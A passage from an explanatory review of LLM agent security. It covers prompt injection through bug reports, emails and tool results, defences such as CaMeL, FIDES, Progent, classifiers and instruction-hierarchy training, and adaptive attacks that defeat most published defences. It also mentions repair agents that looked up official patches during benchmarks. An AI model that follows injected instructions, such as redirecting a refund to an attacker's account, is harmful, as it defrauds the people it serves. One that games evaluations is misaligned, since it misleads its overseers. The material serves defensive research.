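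*PatchBench* therefore uses 213 harder tasks, in which the correct repair always lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. It tests patches with additional malicious inputs, and with harmless inputs to see whether the program still behaves correctly. The three best of the 11 agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when tested with only the original malicious input. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% with the additional malicious inputs, and to roughly half with the tests of normal behaviour. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets didn't help.

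The team also checked for memorised repairs, because models may have seen the developers' published patches in training. On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' patches. For the new tasks, the team moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code. The LiLCVE flaws are also public, so memorised repairs could have raised the success rates on LiLCVE.

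A patch can break a feature and still pass the project's existing tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP, whose range function crashed on one unusual combination of inputs. A patch that rejects inputs of different types stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. However, the function is supposed to accept some of these combinations, such as a number and a numeral written as text, so the patch fails a test that the developers added with their own repair.

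Le and colleagues used tests of this kind for 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Newer models were better than older ones at stopping the reported symptom but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. Scores also depended on what the agents were given. Instructions for building and testing the project raised the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the exploit by about 20%, and some agents with internet access looked up the official repair.

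These results suggest that a newer model would probably repair more of the LiLCVE flaws than the 2026 experiment reported, but that some of the improvement would disappear under stricter tests. A developer who uses an agent for repairs should give it a way to run the project, then test its patch with attacks and legitimate inputs that the agent has not seen.

### Bug reports that mislead the repair agent

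A repair agent reads bug descriptions, which anyone may be able to submit to an open-source project, so a description can carry an indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested this with 750 misleading descriptions based on 150 real repair tasks. The descriptions looked harmless but steered the agent towards a patch that fixed the bug while making the code less secure.

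The agents, which used GPT-5-Mini and two other models, did this in 51.7% of cases on average. An LLM that screened the descriptions beforehand judged 62.3% of them correctly. Checks on the finished patches were less accurate, averaging 39.4% for static analysis tools and 55.4% for an LLM. A project that lets an agent repair its code automatically would therefore give strangers a way to influence that code. Because the patch fixes the reported bug, a maintainer who tests only for that bug would have no reason to reject it.

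### Rewriting tool descriptions

Sometimes the people who run an application can't repair the faulty code, for example because another company operates the MCP server. Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a system that changes the tool's description rather than the server's code, so that the model is less likely to send the tool a dangerous argument.

SpellSmith uses the tool's name, description and arguments to estimate what could go wrong, then adds a warning to the description. For a tool that converts web pages, the warning would state that the tool makes network requests, that the address may come from an attacker, and which requests the model should refuse. SpellSmith can also add a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders the user's request and the planned tool call before making it.

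The team tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in MCP servers. The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Addition to the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

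The warnings clearly affected the model, but their accuracy seems to have made little difference. A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as the intended one and much better than the general warning. The model may have become more cautious about the tool as a whole without understanding the particular risk. Reflection alone did better than the best warning alone.

A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. Shi and colleagues report no results for ordinary tasks, so their figures don't show how often this happens. The prompts used ten established techniques for getting past a model's restrictions, but none were tailored to SpellSmith's warnings. In AutoDojo, tailoring attacks to the defence raised their success rate against several defences.

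The experiment also assumes that the server is honest and that the attack arrives through the user's input, so it doesn't test instructions hidden in a tool's result, such as the email about the kettle. The model's caution offers no protection if someone can call the vulnerable tool directly.

Shi and colleagues claim that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairing the code and costs much less, but the two results measure different things. A code repair works whichever model sends the request, while the effect of a warning may vary between models. Rewriting the description is most useful until the code is repaired. If the shop depends on a server with a known flaw, it can add the warning immediately, but it should stop sending customers' text to that tool if a single successful attack would do serious damage.

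## Limiting what a misled model can do

Warnings in tool descriptions make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but the model still makes the decision. Other repairs limit the damage the model can do when an attacker does mislead it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the rule behind these repairs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that an agent built for arbitrary tasks can meet this rule with current language models, so they ask which narrower agents would still be useful.

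### CaMeL on the refund assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose the clerk has already decided that the broken kettle deserves a refund and types: "Refund order 4417 and answer the customer's message." A model that has seen only this request and the list of tools writes a short program:

1. Look up order 4417 in the database.
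2. Fetch the customer's message about the order.
3. Have another model, which has no tools, draft a reply to the message.
4. Refund the price on the order to the card on the order.
5. Send the draft to the email address on the order.

Ordinary code then runs the program. The customer's message still contains the false notice about a holding account, but the model that chose the steps never reads the message, so the notice can't add a step or change the account in step 4. The model that drafts the reply does read the notice, but it can't call tools, and its output goes only into the email.

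A fixed plan doesn't help when an argument has to come from untrusted text. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to refund the money to whatever account the message names. The program would use the model without tools to extract an account number, then pass that number to the refund function. The clerk requested every step, but anyone who knows the shop's address could have sent the message and chosen the number.

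CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before a tool call runs. The shop's policy might allow refunds only to accounts from its own order records. This account number came from an email, so the check fails and the refund doesn't go through.

Rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker, because the check depends on where the account number came from. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences in AutoDojo and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Developers can't simply add CaMeL to an existing agent, because they have to rebuild the agent around the generated program.

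### Simpler design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call CaMeL's approach "code-then-execute" and describe five simpler patterns. Each leaves an attacker some influence, and a developer can judge how much harm that influence could do in a particular application.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A user's prompt can steer it to the wrong action on the list |
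| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Untrusted text can change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, another reads that text without tools, and ordinary code passes values between them | Untrusted text can change the values |
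| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can still influence the earlier step |

The map-reduce pattern would suit a shop that wants to sort 200 emails into damage reports and other messages. A separate model reads each email and answers yes or no to whether it reports damage. A hostile email could be wrongly sorted as a damage report, but its sender could have achieved that by falsely claiming that a product was broken. The email couldn't affect how the assistant sorts the other 199.

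Context minimisation defends against customers who attack the assistant directly. If a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a kettle and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the model first turns the question into a database search. The application then deletes the customer's message from the model's context, so the model writes its answer from the search results without the instruction.

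### FIDES and labels on data

CaMeL chooses the steps before the agent reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which instead lets the model choose each step as it goes but restricts its choices according to what it has read. FIDES labels all the data the agent handles.

In FIDES, one label on each piece of data records whether it came from a trusted source. Once the model reads anything untrusted, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then forbid actions such as refunds. To keep the context trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted text in a tool result with a variable name. The model can use that name to pass the text, such as a customer's message, to another tool without reading it.

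Another label can list the people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose an injected email makes the agent put one customer's address into a reply to another customer. Neither customer is on both lists, so a policy can block the reply, whereas permissions for individual tools could not.

Sometimes the agent can't choose its next step without information from the hidden text. FIDES can then put a question about the text to a model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model see it. The refund assistant could ask whether a message reports damage and prepare a refund only if the answer is yes.

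Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The zero partly reflects how they set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. They also discounted three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. Across the experiment, they discounted attacks that the policy had blocked, attacks that changed only text, and actions that the policy allowed.

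The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. When nobody attacked it, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the benchmark's four areas, while FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same policy checks and completed only 42%.

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, such as confusing their names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES without policy checks came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent. The researchers didn't optimise FIDES for speed, and its extra model calls add delay and expense.

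### Progent and rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tool calls the agent may make and doesn't track where data came from. Its rules allow or forbid a tool with particular arguments, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. For the request to refund order 4417, the rules might let the assistant look up and refund that order, but not open any other order.

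An LLM writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, after the assistant has looked up the order, the LLM could limit the refund to £38 and to the card in the order record. An injected email could mislead this LLM too, so a separate program, an SMT solver, compares the old and new rules by exact logic. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but it requires approval for changes that add them, such as adding the holding account from the customer's email.

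This guarantee covers only growth in permissions. If the first rules allowed refunds to any account, they already allowed a payment to the attacker. A misled LLM could even narrow the rule to the attacker's account, and Progent would apply the change automatically. The first rules therefore have to be strict, or the shop has to add permanent rules of its own, which Progent supports.

In tests with GPT-4o and fixed attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated agent tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of the tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks.

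In these experiments, every proposed expansion was approved automatically, which the researchers regard as the worst case. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer prompts than one who must approve every action. But tired reviewers approve most of the dangerous requests they see, so a busy reviewer might not match that result.

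AutoDojo tested Progent harder by adapting the attacks. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% without a defence. Progent reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

A tool filter is a coarser version of the same idea. At the start, an LLM picks the tools a task needs, and the application removes the rest. This takes little extra work, but the filter doesn't check the arguments passed to the remaining tools. If the task needs the refund tool, the filter can't prevent a refund to the wrong account.

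### Parsing tool results

Other repairs try to keep the injection from influencing the model at all. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start by observing that tools often return more text than the agent needs. An agent looking up a customer's email address may receive the whole contact record, including a comment field where an attacker could have written an instruction.

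In one system, an LLM specifies before each tool call what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. When the result arrives, an LLM extracts only the data that fits this specification. If a shop's AI assistant needs a delivery date, it receives the date but not an instruction written in the delivery note.

This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. In these cases, another module shows the text to an LLM and checks whether the LLM responds with a tool call. If it does, the module has the LLM remove the words that prompted the call.

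With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the two modules together cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attack from 29.8% to 0.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.5% to 45.4%. Extraction alone worked better for this model if the LLM could see the whole conversation. With that setup, the agent completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded about 0.9% of the time across three fixed styles. The paper gives 0.69%, but that average includes runs without an attack, which count as 0%.

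The extraction can't recognise a false value in the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of a payment to a doctor whose contact record contains the attacker's email address. The address looks valid and the agent calls only the tool the user wanted, so the defence doesn't detect the attack. The notice in the kettle email would get through for the same reason, since the attacker's account number looks like any other. AgentDojo mainly tests whether attackers can trigger unauthorised tools, so the low success rates are weak evidence of how the defence handles such cases.

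### Injection classifiers

An application can run an injection classifier such as PIGuard on each tool result, then remove suspicious text or stop the agent. Developers can add a classifier without changing the agent, and many classifiers are small enough to need little compute.

They also often block legitimate text. In the tests with Qwen3-32B, a classifier from the security company Protect AI reduced the attack success rate from 29.8% to 6.3%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its ordinary tasks. In AutoDojo, this classifier and PIGuard each cut performance on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, and PIGuard still let adapted attacks through.

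Even a better classifier would lack information such as the shop's payment settings. Without them, it can't tell whether a notice that refunds now go to a different account is a fraud or really comes from the payment provider. Blocking all such notices would also block the real ones.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train the model to weigh instructions by where they come from. In instruction-hierarchy training, the model learns to follow the developer's system prompt over the user's request, and both over text in tool results. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign use related methods to train a model to treat marked text as data. This protection needs no extra checks at run time, but someone has to train the model.

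Models trained this way may learn to recognise typical attacks instead of the principle. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CODEL* by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the attacker's goal looked like part of a normal workflow. The goal, the target tool and the location of the text stayed the same. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against the guard system PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, another guard system.

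Their own method, CoDeL, changes the attacks during training. A search program looks for injections that still work against the current model, and the model trains on them. The search then repeats against the improved model. Training rewards the model for refusing the attacker's instruction and separately for making progress on the user's task, so it can't get a high score by refusing everything. The penalty for a successful attack is four times the reward for a refusal.

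CoDeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% in tests on three benchmarks, and the trained agent completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks. This is a much better balance between security and usefulness than the classifiers achieved, although the benchmarks differ. A low attack success rate on a benchmark doesn't show how the trained agent would perform against an attacker who studies it and keeps trying.

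### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The strongest evidence against relying on these methods comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

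| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Classifier | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
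| Classifier | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. The other ten defenses are meant to stop prompt injection. The tests used different benchmarks and models, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the twelve.

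The automated attackers had a lot of computing power, and those attacking classifiers could see the classifier's confidence score. A customer of the shop would normally have neither. But the researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people, who got only limited feedback from the systems. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence therefore can't depend on the attacker having little information.

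Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they found that adapted attacks also got past combinations of classifiers. They didn't test CaMeL, FIDES or Progent, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claims for those systems.

### Security, usefulness and cost compared

The table shows attack success and completed ordinary tasks without each repair and then with it, where both figures exist.

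| Repair | Model and benchmark | Adapted attacks? | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Five models, AgentDojo | Yes | Most effective of ten defences overall | Largest loss on four of the five models | New agent architecture and policies |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | No | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% | Labels, policies and extra model calls |
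| Progent | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | No | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Model calls to write rules, some approvals |
| Progent | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | Yes | 52.4% → 7.7% | Loss of up to 7 points across models | The same |
| Tool filter | Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | No | 29.8% → 7.9% | 83.5% → 72.2% | A model call at the start |
| Tool-result parsing, both modules | Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | No | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% | Extra model calls for tool results |
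| Protect AI classifier | Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | No | 29.8% → 6.3% | 83.5% → 37.1% | A small separate model |
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | Yes | 52.4% → 28.0% | Loss of a quarter to a half | A small separate model |
| Meta-SecAlign | Its own trained model, AgentDojo | Yes | 96% with the repair, against 2% under fixed attacks | – | Training |
| CoDeL | Two base models, three benchmarks | During training | 36.4% → 4.2% | 77.9% with the repair | Repeated attack searches and training |

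The three rows for Qwen3-32B come from the same study and the same attack, so they are the fairest to compare. The tool filter stopped nearly as many attacks as the classifier and kept the agent far more useful. Parsing stopped nearly all attacks but reduced performance on ordinary tasks about as much as the classifier did.

Under the adapted attacks, defences that judge whether text is hostile lost much of their apparent protection, while those that restrict actions lost much less. DRIFT, another design tested in AutoDojo, combines the two approaches by restricting the agent's tool calls and having an LLM judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues found that adapted attacks generally work better against defences that rely on a model while the agent runs.

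A developer can combine both approaches. Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 4.8% on AgentDojo by itself and 0.3% with Progent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. These tests used fixed attacks, but the combination makes sense because a well-trained model makes fewer bad calls and Progent can block some of those that remain. Not every combination helps as much. In their survey, Ling and colleagues call current defences useful building blocks but "weakly compositional".

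### Who writes the policy

Every restriction on actions depends on a correct policy. The shop can write a good one for refunds by requiring that the money go back to the card that paid for the order. A general assistant that reads mail, edits calendars and pays bills needs rules for every tool, and even reasonable rules can block legitimate work. For example, a rule against paying bank accounts given in an email would block payment to a supplier that really had changed its account and announced the change by email.

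FIDES also needs someone to label the data. Some labels are easy to assign, since mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted once an injection classifier has checked it. This would make more tasks possible, but an attacker who got past the classifier would gain the privileges of a trusted source. The researchers warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

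Progent reduces the work by having an LLM write the rules, though the result depends on which LLM is used. With GPT-4o running the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed below 5% for every rule-writing model and fell to 1% with the best. An organization whose agent always performs the same few tasks could avoid this variation by writing its rules once by hand.

### When the next step depends on untrusted text

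Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by whether the agent can choose its actions without reading untrusted data. In about 20 tasks it can't. These make up more than 40% of the tasks in banking and messaging, compared with 5% in office work. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file, even if the file is an ordinary bill.

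Restricted answers make some of these tasks possible, but the attacker can still influence the answer. If the shop lets the assistant read an email and choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, the sender can try to get any of the three. This is acceptable only if each option is safe for a stranger to choose. For instance, the shop could let an email trigger a refund of up to £40 to the original card and send larger claims to a clerk.

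### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may be able to cause harm using only permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another tool call, but it can change everything the email says. Similarly, a customer's message could make the refund assistant send a reply with a false promise, even though every call followed the plan.

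Progent doesn't address attacks that change only the agent's text. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments, but the assistant then can't quote or summarise a customer's message in an email.

Policies based on where data comes from also don't ensure good decisions. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw each transaction's amount and date, but the descriptions came from an untrusted source and stayed hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

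None of these designs can verify that the kettle is broken, so a lying customer may still get the £38. The shop has to deal with that as it would if a human clerk handled refunds, by asking for a photograph or limiting how many refunds one customer can claim.

### Vague requests

A restriction is easiest to derive from a precise request. AutoDojo found that vague requests also make attacks easier. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the content, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases for the two more specific kinds of request.

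Classifiers didn't remove this difference once attackers adapted. With PIGuard, the attack success rate was 54.2% for the vaguest requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a document requires, an injection can look like an ordinary item in that document.

Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for all kinds of request. For many vague requests, they allowed the agent only to read. If the clerk asked the refund assistant to "deal with the new messages", it might read the mail but be unable to pay anyone. The clerk would then have to spend time approving a new permission or naming the refund explicitly, but an unrestricted assistant might have lost the shop money.

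### Use in products

Google sells Model Armor, one of the four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues bypassed. Anthropic documents Claude Code's sandbox and the classifier in its auto mode. Both have the same aim as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, but neither depends on data labels or a plan made before the agent reads anything.

The evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent comes from research experiments, which don't show that any company uses them in a product. Microsoft's researchers released a tutorial and code for FIDES. In their own tests, Progent's developers connected it to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the programming agent OpenHands, and measured attack success rates of around 1%. The makers of those products may not have adopted Progent.

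Progent would be the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent. Developers can build it in with a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's model and MCP connections through a proxy without changing the agent. The proxy can't check tools built into the agent, so a shop using it would have to make sure refunds go through an outside server.
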